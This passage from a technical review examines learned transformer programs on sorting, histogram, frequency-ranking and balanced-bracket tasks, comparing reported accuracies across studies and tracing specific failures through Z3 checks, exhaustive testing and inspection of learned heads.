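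The five final scores average about 80%, with a standard deviation of about 28 points. With that much variation, a comparison between two training methods would need roughly 20 seeds per method to detect a 25-point difference in average accuracy four times out of five. This estimate is crude, because it comes from five runs and the scores do not follow a bell curve, but it shows that comparing single runs can establish little on this task.

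### Checking the program that survived

A score of 100% on a sample had already been misleading for the histogram, so Lee and colleagues checked the successful double-histogram program more thoroughly. They used an existing tool that translates a trained model and its task into logical constraints for Z3, a solver that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. For a given input length, Z3 checks whether any legal input leads to a wrong output.

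If Z3 finds such an input, the input is only a candidate counterexample, because the translation could contain a mistake. Lee and colleagues run the extracted Python code on it and accept it only if the code gives a wrong answer. Otherwise they exclude that input and search again, up to 20 times. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the program is correct at that length, provided the translation is faithful. If Z3 runs out of time, the check is inconclusive.

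The solver found no errors up to a total length of seven (six ordinary tokens and the start marker). The length-seven query alone took 5,923 seconds, or about 100 minutes. At length eight, the solver had not finished after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and again found no errors.

Running the program on every input was probably the better method at length seven too. Only 46,656 inputs of that length exist, so the solver's running time averaged about an eighth of a second per input, and a small Python program should take less than that. A solver could in principle help when there are too many inputs to run, but for this program it became too slow before that point.

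The verified program has 64 heads and 32 lookup tables, though two of each would be enough. The check did not cover the roughly 1.7 million inputs with eight ordinary tokens, although the training data included such inputs.

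## Sorting

Learned sorting programs score nearly perfectly on sampled tests, but when Lee and colleagues ran five normally trained sorters on every possible input, all five made mistakes. Adding training examples had fixed the histogram program, but most attempts to fix the sorters the same way made them worse.

### A sorter that only counts

A program can sort without comparing any two tokens, because it only has to know how often each value occurs. For the input 3 1 4 1, the counts are:

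| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cumulative count | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each output position gets the first value whose cumulative count is at least the position's number. Positions 1 and 2 get a 1, position 3 gets a 3 and position 4 gets a 4. The reference program by Lee and colleagues follows this plan with three layers, each with one numerical head per symbol. It counts the values, accumulates the counts and looks up the value for each position.

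Lee and colleagues do not claim that their program is the smallest possible, and in fact one layer is enough, because the classifier can do the last two steps. Let $C_v$ be the cumulative count of value $v$. At position $p$, suppose that label $c$ gets the score

$$c\left(p-\tfrac12\right)-\sum_{v<c} C_v.$$

Going from label $c-1$ to label $c$ changes the score by $p-\tfrac12-C_{c-1}$. This change is positive when fewer than $p$ tokens are smaller than $c$, so the score rises until the correct label and falls after it. At position 3 in the example, the labels 0 to 4 score 0, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 3, and the program correctly outputs 3. The score's first term is fixed for each position and label, and the second is a weighted sum of counts, so the classifier can compute both. Four counting heads are enough for five symbols.

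Categorical heads can replace the counting heads. Six of them could each copy the token from a different fixed position, and each copied token $x$ would lower the score of every label $c > x$ by $c-x$, giving the same total. A program can therefore sort exactly by adding up each token's contribution to the scores, provided that it counts every token once and with the right weight.

### The "less than" comparison

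Hand-written RASP sorters usually work differently. For each token, they count the smaller tokens and any earlier copies of the same value, then move the token to the position given by that count. Weiss and colleagues' version needs only two layers and one head.

The method is awkward for a transformer program because each query value can match only one key value. To count the tokens smaller than 3, the predicate would have to match 3 with 0, 1 and 2. With a single match, the head can count the 2s, for example, but not the 0s and 1s. A program can instead use a separate head for each value, but this amounts to the counting method.

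Friedman and colleagues tried looser tables, in which training can switch each entry on or off independently. These tables would allow the comparison but brought no clear gain in accuracy, so the lack of the comparison is probably not what limits the programs' performance.

### What training finds instead

Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines, with two layers of four heads and an accuracy above 99%. They found a collection of rules of thumb, including this first-layer head, shown here with plainer names and without its rules for positions 0 and 7:

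```
def wanted_token(query_pos, key_token):
    if query_pos in {1, 2}:
        return key_token == "1"
    if query_pos in {3, 4, 5, 6}:
        return key_token == "4"

found = aggregate(
    select_closest(tokens, positions, wanted_token), tokens)
```

At the first two positions, the head copies a 1 if the input contains one. At the next four, it copies a 4 if there is one. Otherwise it copies the start marker. In the classifier, a copied 1 raises the score of the answer 1, and a copied 4 raises the score of the answer 4. On the input 4 1 3, this gives:

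| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Copied by the head | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Correct output | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The evidence is right at positions 1 and 3 but wrong at position 2, where other parts of the program have to outweigh it. On the input 4 1 1, the head copies the same three tokens, and all three are correct. The head detects whether a 1 is present but does not count the 1s, so the program needs another variable to distinguish the two inputs.

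The strength of the evidence also varies with the position. If all six-token inputs are equally likely, a value that the head finds is the correct output this often:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value sought | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct when found | 29% | 57% | 2% | 13% | 47% | 100% |

If the input contains a 4, the last position of the output must be 4, but the 4 is only weak evidence about position 3. The classifier adds the same amount for a copied 4 at both positions because the weight depends only on the copied value. The `positions` variable and the other heads have to account for the difference between positions. The evidence is more reliable when the head finds no 4, since an input without a 4 can't have a 4 in its output.

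Friedman and colleagues found a more elaborate mechanism by stepping through a sorting program in an ordinary Python debugger. A second-layer head copies the output of a first-layer head, and together they carry a token from an early position to later positions and a token from a late position to earlier ones. This is useful because the correct output at any position can depend on tokens anywhere in the input. The two heads only move tokens, so other parts of the program still have to determine their order.

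Such chains are common in transformer programs. In conference slides, Friedman and colleagues give figures for larger programs, pooled over the seven benchmark tasks. The output of an earlier head is copied by 38% of categorical heads in the second layer and 58% in the third. In the first layer, 83% use `positions` as the key and 17% use `tokens`, so a head that searches for a particular token, like the one above, is less typical than one that copies from a set position.

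### Scores on sampled tests

All the published token accuracies for sorting at the benchmark's standard size are close to 100%:

| Study | Model | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Original, three layers of eight heads | 99.83% |
| Friedman and colleagues | Categorical variables only, three layers of two heads | 99.99% |
| Oosterlaar and colleagues | Original, one layer | 100% |
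| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Original, retrained | 99.98% |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Score-based heads | 99.96% |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Full modified method | 99.86% |
| Lee and colleagues | Original, three layers of 16 heads | 100.00% |

Removing the numerical heads lowered performance on the histogram tasks but not on sorting, so a learned sorter does not need a built-in way to count. The best categorical-only program has six heads, the same number that the copying method above requires, but this could be a coincidence because Friedman and colleagues do not describe how the program works. Its two heads per layer are also outside the range of their stated search. The additive method shows that the one-layer result of Oosterlaar and colleagues could come from a fully correct sorter, although a perfect test score does not prove that it does.

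Sorting is the only benchmark task on which the full method of Lai-Dang and colleagues scored lower than their rerun of the original. It made about seven times as many token errors, though its program had 895 active rules instead of 945. Both error rates were so low that a different seed could easily reverse the order. On a harder version with a vocabulary size and maximum length of 16, their method still reached 87.6%.

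### Running every input

The best sorting program from Lee and colleagues' search also sorted every sequence in its sampled test set correctly, but it returns 1 3 3 3 3 3 for the input 3 3 3 3 3 3.

This program chooses each output by adding up scores, so unlike a sorter that moves tokens, it can output a value that isn't in the input. The first output is rarely a 3. Only 63 of the 15,625 six-token inputs require one, since every token has to be a 3 or a 4. A program that relies on typical patterns therefore strongly favors a smaller value in that position, and in this case the evidence against the smaller value was too weak.

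Lee and colleagues measured how common such failures are by testing five hard models on all 19,530 inputs of one to six tokens. The models, trained on naturally sampled data with different seeds, gave 4, 9, 9, 13 and 20 wrong answers, an average of 11, or about one input in 1,800. If a model fails on nine of these inputs, a random test of 2,000 would miss all nine almost 40% of the time. A search that keeps the best of 240 runs is therefore likely to end with a perfect score whether or not the program is correct.

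The failure rate may be higher on unfamiliar inputs. With 16,000 distinct training inputs, only 3,530 would be new to a model, and eleven failures among those would be an error rate of about 0.3%. The published totals do not show whether the failures were on new inputs.

### Attempts at repair

Lee and colleagues first tried the histogram recipe, with its 45% share of high-count inputs. All five retrained models now sorted six identical tokens correctly, but they made more mistakes overall. Lowering the share to 15% or 30% did not help.

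The next recipe targeted the kinds of input that models still got wrong. These had five or six tokens, with one value occurring three or four times and each of the others once. All five models still made mistakes, including some on inputs with identical tokens.

Lee and colleagues then suspected that repeated hard examples were crowding out other inputs. Their last two mixtures kept a base of distinct, naturally sampled inputs and added both kinds of hard example. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 19,530 for each seed.

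| Training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural samples only | 13 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 11.0 |
| 45% high-count inputs | 76 | 47 | 33 | 34 | 49 | 47.8 |
| 15% high-count inputs | 262 | 85 | 62 | 31 | 67 | 101.4 |
| 30% high-count inputs | 579 | 128 | 397 | 29 | 16 | 229.8 |
| 30% targeted failure cases | 13 | 15 | 51 | 22 | 67 | 33.6 |
| Distinct base, 30% mixture | 68 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 15.0 |
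| Distinct base, 50% mixture | 1 | 22 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 11.6 |

No recipe averaged fewer errors than natural sampling, and only one of the 30 retrained models made no errors. Lee and colleagues use that model for the sorting entry in their summary of final results, which lists no failures on any input in the range. They note that they selected it from about 30 exploratory runs and that it does not show a reliable repair. Several other runs ended with only one or two failures, so one run with none could well be luck. The same seed gave 14 wrong answers with the 50% mixture.

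The average may understate how well the 30% mixture with the distinct base performs. Four of its five models made between zero and four mistakes, and the fifth made 68. Its median is 2 mistakes, compared with 9 for natural sampling. The mixture may help in most runs and fail badly in a few, but five seeds are too few to tell. Running more would take little compute, since Lee and colleagues estimate that all the sorting and histogram repairs together took between three and eight GPU hours.

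### Why the histogram was easier to repair

The crowding-out explanation fits a large difference between the two tasks. If the sorting recipe used as many inputs with identical tokens as the histogram recipe, 27% of its training examples came from 30 distinct inputs, one for each combination of five symbols and six lengths. Natural samples can cover most of the sorting range, so these repetitions replaced inputs that the models would otherwise have seen. A histogram training set covers only about 5% of its range in any case, and the program gets the rest right because it counts in a general way.

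This explanation is incomplete. If it were the whole story, the largest share of high-count inputs would cause the most failures, but the 45% recipe had the lowest average of the three. Results also vary widely within a recipe, from 16 to 579 failures at a share of 30%. Some of this variation may come from annealing, as in the double histogram.

The way the programs compute their answers probably matters too. The histogram repair only had to reweight a correct count already held in one variable. If a sorter relies on rules of thumb like those in the inspected program, no single variable holds the information it needs. For six 3s, the first output must be 3, but if one of them becomes a 1, the first output must be 1. The program has to detect that one token through many heads, each with its own weights. Changing those weights to correct six 3s also changes the scores for thousands of other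 inputs, some of which the program had only narrowly got right.

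## Ranking values by frequency

Learned sorters fail on about one input in 1,800, but the best learned program for frequency ranking gets about five out of six whole answers wrong. The papers call the task Most-Freq, although it asks for more than the most frequent value. A program has to list each distinct value once, most frequent first, and order ties by first appearance. For the input 5 4 5 4 1, the answer is 5 4 1:

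| Value | 5 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| First position | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The answer has three values and the input has five, so the last two output positions hold a start marker as filler.

### What a correct program has to do

Finding only the most frequent value is easy. One numerical head per symbol can count the values, and the classifier can use each count as the score of the matching answer. Ordinary transformers learn something similar. Bakalova (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, converted a small transformer trained on this simpler task into a two-step program that averages all the tokens and then picks the largest entry.

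Finding the second most frequent value is harder because the classifier can only pick the highest score. The program needs to compute each value's rank before the classifier runs. If a variable held the ranks, one categorical head could copy to each output position a token whose rank equals the position's number. If no rank matched, the head would copy the start marker by default, which is the correct filler.

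Weiss and colleagues compute the ranking in RASP by sorting the values by a key built from their frequencies. This requires a "less than" comparison, which transformer programs lack. A program that sorts by value can avoid the comparison because the order of the values never changes, but the order by frequency depends on the input.

The reference program by Lee and colleagues replaces the comparison with a very large lookup table. Its heads find each value's count and first position, and the table maps these and the output position to the answer. The program has two layers, but its table grows roughly as $N^V$, where $N$ is the sequence length and $V$ is the number of ordinary symbols. At the benchmark's size, this gives $8^6 = 262{,}144$ entries, close to the total number of possible inputs (335,922), so the table saves little over listing every input and its answer. With a length of 16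 and 14 symbols, it would have about $7 \times 10^{16}$ entries.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that this is the smallest solution, and a program could compare the values in pairs instead. For each pair, one small table can compare the two counts, another can compare the two first positions, and a third can combine the results. Six symbols form 15 pairs, so this simple version needs 45 tables, plus more to add up how many values rank above each one. The largest network in the grid has 32 tables, each with only two inputs. A known solution for reversal fits easily into the trained networks, but these studies give no correct program for frequency ranking that fits, so the failures on that task could come from the architecture's size limits as well as from training.

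### Ties are the normal case

Ties alone can't explain the learned programs' low accuracy. Of all seven-token inputs over six symbols, 95% contain at least one tie, so a program that ignored the order of first appearance could rarely be sure of a correct answer. But if it ranked the counts perfectly and ordered tied values at random, it would still get about 29% of these inputs entirely right, and slightly more of those with five or six tokens, whereas the best learned program gets 16.45%.

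Its token accuracy of 82.89% looks much better partly because of the filler. In a random seven-token input, filler takes up 38% of output positions on average. If the program got all the filler right, it got only about 72% of the ranked values right.

### Scores across studies

Frequency ranking had the lowest score of the seven original tasks in 2023, and no later study got far above 83% at the standard size.

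| Study | Model | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Original, best of 40 runs | 75.69% |
| Friedman and colleagues | Categorical variables only | 64.13% |
| Oosterlaar and colleagues | Original, published settings | 82.39% |
| Oosterlaar and colleagues | Original, wider search | 83.14% |
| Sochirca and colleagues | Original, published settings | 82.07% |
| Menon and Beloglazov | Original, one seed | 72.95% |
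| Menon and Beloglazov | With running counts, one seed | 75.54% |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Original, retrained | 76.44% |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Full modified method | 80.80% |
| Lee and colleagues | Original, best of 240 runs | 82.89% |

Oosterlaar and colleagues found that this was the only task on which extra layers made a notable difference. Their best network was the largest in their search, with four layers of 16 heads and eight tables, but it gained less than a point over the published settings. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, sequence accuracy ranged from 6.7% to 19.1% across seeds. Their best program scored 16.45%, below the top of that range, because they chose it by token accuracy.

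Counting is probably not the main obstacle. Friedman and colleagues' best score fell by 12 points without numerical heads, compared with 43 on the double histogram. Menon and Beloglazov gave the network a running count of every value at each position, which also shows whether a token is appearing for the first time. This supplied most of the raw information that the task needs, but accuracy rose by less than three points, and even that gain could be chance because they used only one seed.

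### Three changes to the design

Lai-Dang and colleagues tested their modifications most thoroughly on this task. They made three changes.

**Sharper choices during training.** With the original Gumbel-softmax, every option keeps some weight until the temperature is very low. An alternative formula, sparsemax, can set a weight to exactly zero. Without noise, options with scores of 2 and 1 get these weights:

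| Temperature | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 58% and 42% | 67% and 33% |
| 1.0 | 73% and 27% | 100% and 0% |

The modified method blends the two as the temperature $\tau$ falls from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$:

$$y = (1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{soft}} + \alpha\,y_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau_1-\tau}{\tau_1-\tau_2}.$$

Training therefore starts with softmax, which keeps many options open, and ends with sparsemax, which commits to a few.

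**A gate between two kinds of attention.** Each categorical head computes one attention pattern from its predicate and another from learned scores. A gate $g$ between 0 and 1 mixes them:

$$A = g\,A_{\text{rule}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{score}}.$$

A small network sets $g$ from the distance between the rule-based pattern and a reference pattern. Lai-Dang and colleagues treat a large distance as a sign of uncertainty, in which case the gate should favor the scores. The reference starts uniform and gradually turns into the head's own top choice. Early in training, a sharply focused pattern is therefore far from the reference, even though the head is not uncertain. By the end, the distance is close to zero, so it gives the gate little information.

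The modified numerical head includes a position-dependent number, partly learned and partly fixed, in each value it sums, which suits frequency ranking well. For example, if a match at position $j$ adds $1 + 2^{-j}$, the input 5 4 5 4 1 gives sums of 2.625 for 5, about 2.31 for 4 and about 1.03 for 1, which is the correct order. This works for every input because the fractions always add up to less than 1, so they never outweigh a difference in counts. When counts are equal, the value that appears first gets the larger sum, because its first fraction is larger than all later ones together. A single head could compute a complete sort key this way, although the program would still have to turn the keys into ranks. However, the sums would no longer be whole numbers, and Friedman and colleagues warned that learned numerical values may make it impossible to write out a lookup table by listing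 every input.

### Which change helped?

Lai-Dang and colleagues trained a model for every combination of the three changes. Program length is again their count of active rules.

| Softmax–sparsemax blend | Gate | Position information | Token accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80.80% | 894 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 78.25% | 850 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 75.01% | 939 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 78.62% | 938 |
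| Yes | No | No | 73.61% | 920 |
| No | Yes | No | 77.34% | 896 |
| No | No | Yes | 76.26% | 1,028 |
| No | No | No | 76.44% | 1,334 |

The scores range from 73.61% to 80.80%, with the lowest from the blend on its own. The full method scores 4.4 points higher than the original. Averaged over the combinations of the other two changes, the gate raised accuracy by 3.4 points and position information raised it by 1.3, while the blend lowered it by about a quarter of a point. The table gives one score per combination and no spread across seeds, so only the gate's effect stands out, and even that is uncertain. Position information made no difference on its own. It could in principle supply the whole sort key, but the model may not have learned to use it that way.

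The reduction in length is more consistent, since each change shortened the program on its own. However, the definition of length does not cover the learned scores, and Lai-Dang and colleagues' published example code contains only ordinary predicates. It is therefore unclear how much of the score-based attention the count of 894 includes.

### A re-implementation that scored lower

Lee and colleagues implemented all three changes themselves and got much worse results than with the original design. They also tried raising and lowering the temperature in three cycles, and training on more data. Each row of the table summarizes five seeds.

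| Training | Lowest | Highest | Mean token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, 20,000 examples requested | 80.90% | 82.40% | 81.78% |
| Original method, 50,000 examples requested | 68.01% | 70.11% | 69.16% |
| Changes from Lai-Dang and colleagues | 60.13% | 68.91% | 64.98% |
| Three temperature cycles | 47.63% | 59.33% | 55.38% |

The modified method's best seed scored 12 points below the original's worst, so bad luck with seeds can't explain the gap. But the experiment was not a close replication:

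- Lee and colleagues used one network size, with four layers of 16 heads and two tables. Lai-Dang and colleagues searched over smaller networks, with at most three layers of eight heads, and reported the best.
- The re-implementation also changed the categorical and numerical embeddings, the vectors that represent the inputs. The 2025 study kept the token and position embeddings fixed on these tasks.
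- The 2025 study used 10,000 training examples, compared with about 16,000 in the re-implementation.

The 2025 paper is also ambiguous in places. Its formula raises $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 as the temperature falls, but its appendix sets $\alpha$ to 1 at high temperatures and 0 at low ones, which would reverse the transition. Its table of settings omits $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. Another table gives a length and vocabulary size of 16 for this task, while the text gives 8. The text is probably right, because Sochirca and colleagues got only 53.76% with the original method when the length and vocabulary size were both 16.

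The low scores therefore do not show that the 2025 results were wrong. They also can't show which of the three changes lowered accuracy, because the re-implementation combined them. However, the 2025 gain depends on a weak baseline of 76.44%. The original method reached about 82% in three other studies, higher than the full modified method's 80.80%. There is not yet good evidence that the changes make frequency ranking more accurate than it is with a well-trained original.

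The drop with more data is also hard to explain. Sochirca and colleagues got scores between 79% and 82% at every dataset size they tested, up to 100,000 examples. They used a different network, with three layers of eight heads and four tables, so the drop may be specific to Lee and colleagues' setup.

### A correct count and a wrong answer

Lee and colleagues traced one failure through their best original program. The input is 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, in which 4 occurs four times, 3 twice and 1 once. The correct answer is 4 3 1, but the program returns 4 4 1. The input has no ties, so the tie rule did not cause the error.

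One numerical head counts the 4s for the first two output positions. With plainer names and without its other rules, it looks like this:

```
def count_fours(query_pos, key_token):
    if query_pos in {1, 2}:
        return key_token == "4"

count = aggregate_sum(
    select(tokens, positions, count_fours), ones)
```

The head correctly outputs 4 at both positions. At the second position, the classifier's scores are:

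| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the answer 3 would score slightly higher than the answer 4. The count lowers both scores but lowers the score for 3 far more. Each additional 4 in the input gives the answer 4 an advantage of about 1.8 points over the answer 3.

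That makes sense for the first position, where many 4s make 4 the likely answer, but it is wrong for the second. A value that fills four of seven places must rank first, so it can't rank second. The classifier applies the same weight at both positions, and the weight's effect can only grow with the count, so the classifier can't express a rule such as "4 belongs in second place if it occurs twice, but not if it occurs four times". A lookup table could express that rule, but other parts of the program would have to supply and use the table.

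The count only partly explains the error. The correct answer, 3, has only the third-highest total, and the answer 1 is among those above it, at 10.887. The head's output may also feed later parts of the program, so subtracting its direct contribution does not show what the program would do without the head.

### Training on ties

An earlier error analysis found that failures often involved ties, so Lee and colleagues retrained the network on data with more of them. They aimed for 40% of inputs to have at least three values tied for the highest count, compared with 13.5% of random seven-token inputs. With the selected model, token accuracy rose from 82.89% to 86.18% and sequence accuracy rose from 16.45% to 57.60%.

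Several things changed at once, so the increase can't be credited to the ties alone:

- The new score comes from the soft model, not from the extracted program.
- The test set has the same altered mix of inputs as the training set.
- The request for data rose from 20,000 examples to 100,000.
- The model is slightly larger, with nine possible values per categorical variable instead of eight.
- Inputs have three to seven tokens instead of one to seven.

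The new test may well be easier. In an input of three to five tokens, three values can tie for the highest count only if all the tokens are different. The correct answer is then a copy of the input, which requires no ranking. The scores fit this explanation. Token accuracy rose by only three points while sequence accuracy rose by 41, so the errors must now be concentrated in fewer answers. If answer lengths are similar, about a third of the tokens in a wrong answer are now incorrect, up from a fifth. Perhaps the model handles the added inputs well but still does badly on many of the others.

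The retrained program still fails on 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, but it now returns 4 1 1. At the second position, the input token is 3, and a head correctly counts two 3s. The scores there are:

| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| Count of 3s | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Total | 9.036 | 13.771 |

Again, the right answer is ahead until a correct count puts it behind. The published rule makes the head count 3s wherever the input token is a 3. If its other rules count the local token in the same way, its output is just a number, and the classifier's weight can't depend on which token was counted. This is harmless in the histogram task, because the number is the answer. The retrained program nearly repeated the old mistake, since the answer 4 lost to 1 by less than 0.005.

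These traces explain two wrong answers, but not how either program ranks values in general. Each program has 96 components (64 heads and 32 tables) and more than 2,000 lines of code, excluding the classifier weights. Lee and colleagues do not claim to have recovered either program's full algorithm.

They also used the Z3 solver to search for failures in the retrained program, and found some at every total length from three to seven. The solver checked only that an answer lists the right values and that their counts never increase, so it did not test the order of tied values. The shortest failing input has just two ordinary tokens, fewer than the minimum in the new training data. With two tokens, either order passes the check, so the program must have listed the wrong values.

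## Recognising balanced brackets

Learned programs do much better on brackets than on frequency ranking. They get about 99% of labels right, and the best programs get more than 95% of whole answers right. However, many of the test labels are easy to predict, and a program can reach a similar score without matching brackets properly.

The Dyck languages consist of correctly balanced bracket strings. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket, as in `(())()`, and Dyck-2 has two, as in `({})`. In Dyck-2, each closing bracket must match the latest bracket that is still open, so `({)}` is not balanced. A program has to label every prefix of the string as balanced (T), still completable (P) or invalid (F). Adding more brackets cannot repair an invalid prefix, so every label after the first F is also F.

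### Counting and matching

For Dyck-1, it is enough to keep a running balance of opening minus closing brackets and to remember whether it has ever been negative:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( |
| Balance | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Label | P | P | P | T | F | F |

At position 6 the balance is back to zero, but the bracket at position 5 is still unmatched. A rule that used only the current balance would mislabel about 27% of positions in random strings of fifteen brackets.

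A transformer program can do this in two layers. In the first layer, one numerical head counts the opening brackets so far, another counts the closing ones, and a lookup table turns the two counts into "negative", "zero" or "positive". In the second layer, a numerical head counts the positions marked "negative". The classifier outputs F if there are any. Otherwise, it outputs T if the current position is marked "zero" and P if it is marked "positive". This program fits in the smallest network of the 2023 search.

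Dyck-2 is harder because counts alone don't settle it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | { | { | } | ) | } |
| Still open | ( | ({ | ({{ | ({ | – | – |
| Label | P | P | P | P | F | F |

The bracket at position 5 should close a brace but closes a parenthesis. Each type's balance never goes negative and ends at zero, so a program that counted the two types separately would output P at position 5 and T at position 6.

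A correct program can compute how deeply each bracket is nested, and then compare each closing bracket with the latest opening bracket at the same depth. Weiss and colleagues had to add an operation to RASP for this, called "select best", because `select` returns every match and not just the latest. Transformer programs already have something equivalent. A categorical head takes the nearest match, and on the bracket tasks a mask hides all later positions, so the nearest match is also the latest. The steps still have to run one after another, which may take more layers than most of the trained networks have. (There is also a proof that transformers with hard attention, where each head reads a single position, can't recognize Dyck-2, but it concerns strings of unlimited length.)

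### Many labels are easy

Half of the strings in the data are fully random, without a valid start. Such a string begins with a closing bracket half the time, which makes all fifteen labels F. The random half therefore looks like this:

| Random strings of fifteen brackets | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strings in which every label is F | 50% | 50% |
| Share of F among all labels | 70% | 88% |
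| Number of possible strings | 32,768 | 1.07 billion |

On these strings, a program that always answered F would get 70% or 88% of the labels right, and every label right in half of the strings. Even a program that checks the brackets has only one difficult step in most strings, because once it detects the first violation it only has to keep answering F.

About a quarter of all strings drawn start with a closing bracket. Their share of the finished Dyck-1 dataset is probably above a third, because the generator discards duplicates, which are more common among the other strings. There are so few possible strings that the 16,000 training examples cover about half of all possible Dyck-1 inputs. As with sorting, a high test score on Dyck-1 is therefore weak evidence that a program has learned a general method. Memorization is not a serious concern for Dyck-2.

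### Scores

All the token accuracies at the standard size are close to 98% or above:

| Study | Model | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Original, best of 40 runs | 99.30% | 99.09% |
| Friedman and colleagues | Categorical variables only | 99.43% | 99.17% |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Original, retrained | 99.69% | 97.98% |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Full modified method | 99.93% | 98.14% |
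| Lee and colleagues | Original, best of 240 runs | 99.89% | 99.35% |

Lee and colleagues also report sequence accuracies of 98.60% on Dyck-1 and 95.75% on Dyck-2 for their two programs. Together with the token accuracies, these imply that a wrong Dyck-1 answer contains about 1.2 wrong labels on average, and usually only one, while a wrong Dyck-2 answer contains about 2.3 on average.

Surprisingly, the programs with only categorical variables score slightly higher, even though Friedman and colleagues call counting the most natural way to solve both tasks. The gaps of 0.13 and 0.08 points could be chance, but removing the counting heads clearly did no harm here, whereas it lowered the score on the double histogram by 43 points. The programs either track the balance in some other way or rely on inexact patterns that work well enough for fifteen brackets.

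Lai-Dang and colleagues cut the Dyck-1 error rate from 0.31% to 0.07% and shortened both programs by 16% to 19%, from about 1,300 active rules to fewer than 1,100. Their Dyck-2 result is only 0.16 points above their rerun of the original method, and almost a point below what the original reached in 2023.

The learned code is long even though the Dyck-1 algorithm is short. The best Dyck-1 program from 2023 has 9,975 lines before pruning and 892 after, more than the program for any other benchmark task. This must be partly because variables on the bracket tasks have 16 possible values instead of 8, which makes the lookup tables larger.

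### A learned circuit for mismatched pairs

Friedman and colleagues print one piece of a Dyck-2 program in full. It detects an opening bracket followed immediately by a closing bracket of the wrong type. With plainer names and without some of its cases, it looks like this:

```
# Layer 1, attention: copy the bracket one place back
previous = aggregate(
    select_closest(positions, positions, one_back), tokens)

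# Layer 1, lookup table: flag a mismatched pair
def classify_pair(bracket, previous):
    if (previous, bracket) in {("(", "}"), ("{", ")")}:
        return 13
    # other pairs return 0, 4 or 7

# Layer 2, attention: look for a flag and copy it
flag = aggregate(
    select_closest(pair_class, positions, key_is_13), pair_class)
```

The number 13 is an arbitrary label. On `({)}`, the circuit works as follows:

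| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | { | ) | } |
| Copied by layer 1 | start marker | ( | { | ) |
| Class of the pair | 7 | 7 | 13 | 4 |
| Correct label | P | P | F | F |

The table flags the mismatch at position 3. At position 4, the second-layer head attends to that flag and copies it, so the classifier can keep outputting F. This mechanism can carry an error forward over any distance within the string.

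At position 3 only, however, the head looks for a 4 instead of a 13. On `(}(`, where the mismatch is at position 2, it therefore does not carry the flag to position 3, although it does carry it to position 4 and beyond. Other parts of the program have to compensate for the missing flag. Looking for a 4 still has some use, because a 4 usually means a closing bracket after another closing bracket, and two closing brackets among the first three always make a string invalid.

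The circuit also can't detect mismatches between brackets that aren't adjacent. In `({{})`, the last bracket is wrong, but the bracket just before it is a closing brace, so the pair gets class 4. The same pair ends the valid string `({})`, so no rule that reads only adjacent brackets can tell the two endings apart.

Such cases are rare in the data. In random Dyck-2 strings of fifteen brackets, the first violation has these causes:

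| First violation | Share of strings |
|---|---|
| A closing bracket with nothing open | 59% |
| A mismatch with the bracket just before | 35% |
| A mismatch with an earlier bracket | 6% |
| None | 1% |

A program could therefore combine this circuit with a single balance for both types of bracket and get about 94% of random strings entirely right without ever matching distant brackets. It would do at least as well on strings with a valid start, because their random part also begins with nothing open and has less room for a distant mismatch. The best program in Lee and colleagues' search got 95.75%. That program may work differently, and it must handle at least some distant mismatches or use other tricks, but a score in the mid-nineties is not evidence that a program has learned to match brackets.

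### Deeper networks

The reference programs by Lee and colleagues have six layers for both tasks, while their search stopped at four. They therefore trained six-layer networks with 16 heads and eight lookup tables in each layer. These are the sequence accuracies on 2,000 test strings:

| Network | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best from search | 98.60% | 95.75% |
| Six layers, seed 1 | 97.55% | 81.90% |
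| Six layers, seed 2 | 97.20% | 91.70% |
| Six layers, seed 3 | 90.15% | 86.50% |
| Six layers, seed 4 | 96.05% | 84.40% |
| Six layers, seed 5 | 94.95% | 96.50% |

The deep networks solved neither task. On Dyck-1, they all did worse than the best shallower network. On Dyck-2, one seed did slightly better, with 70 wrong answers instead of 85, but this could easily be chance. The other four did clearly worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the deep networks because the first row shows the best of 240 runs. Still, the best Dyck-2 program from the search had only two layers, so a lack of depth did not hold the others back.

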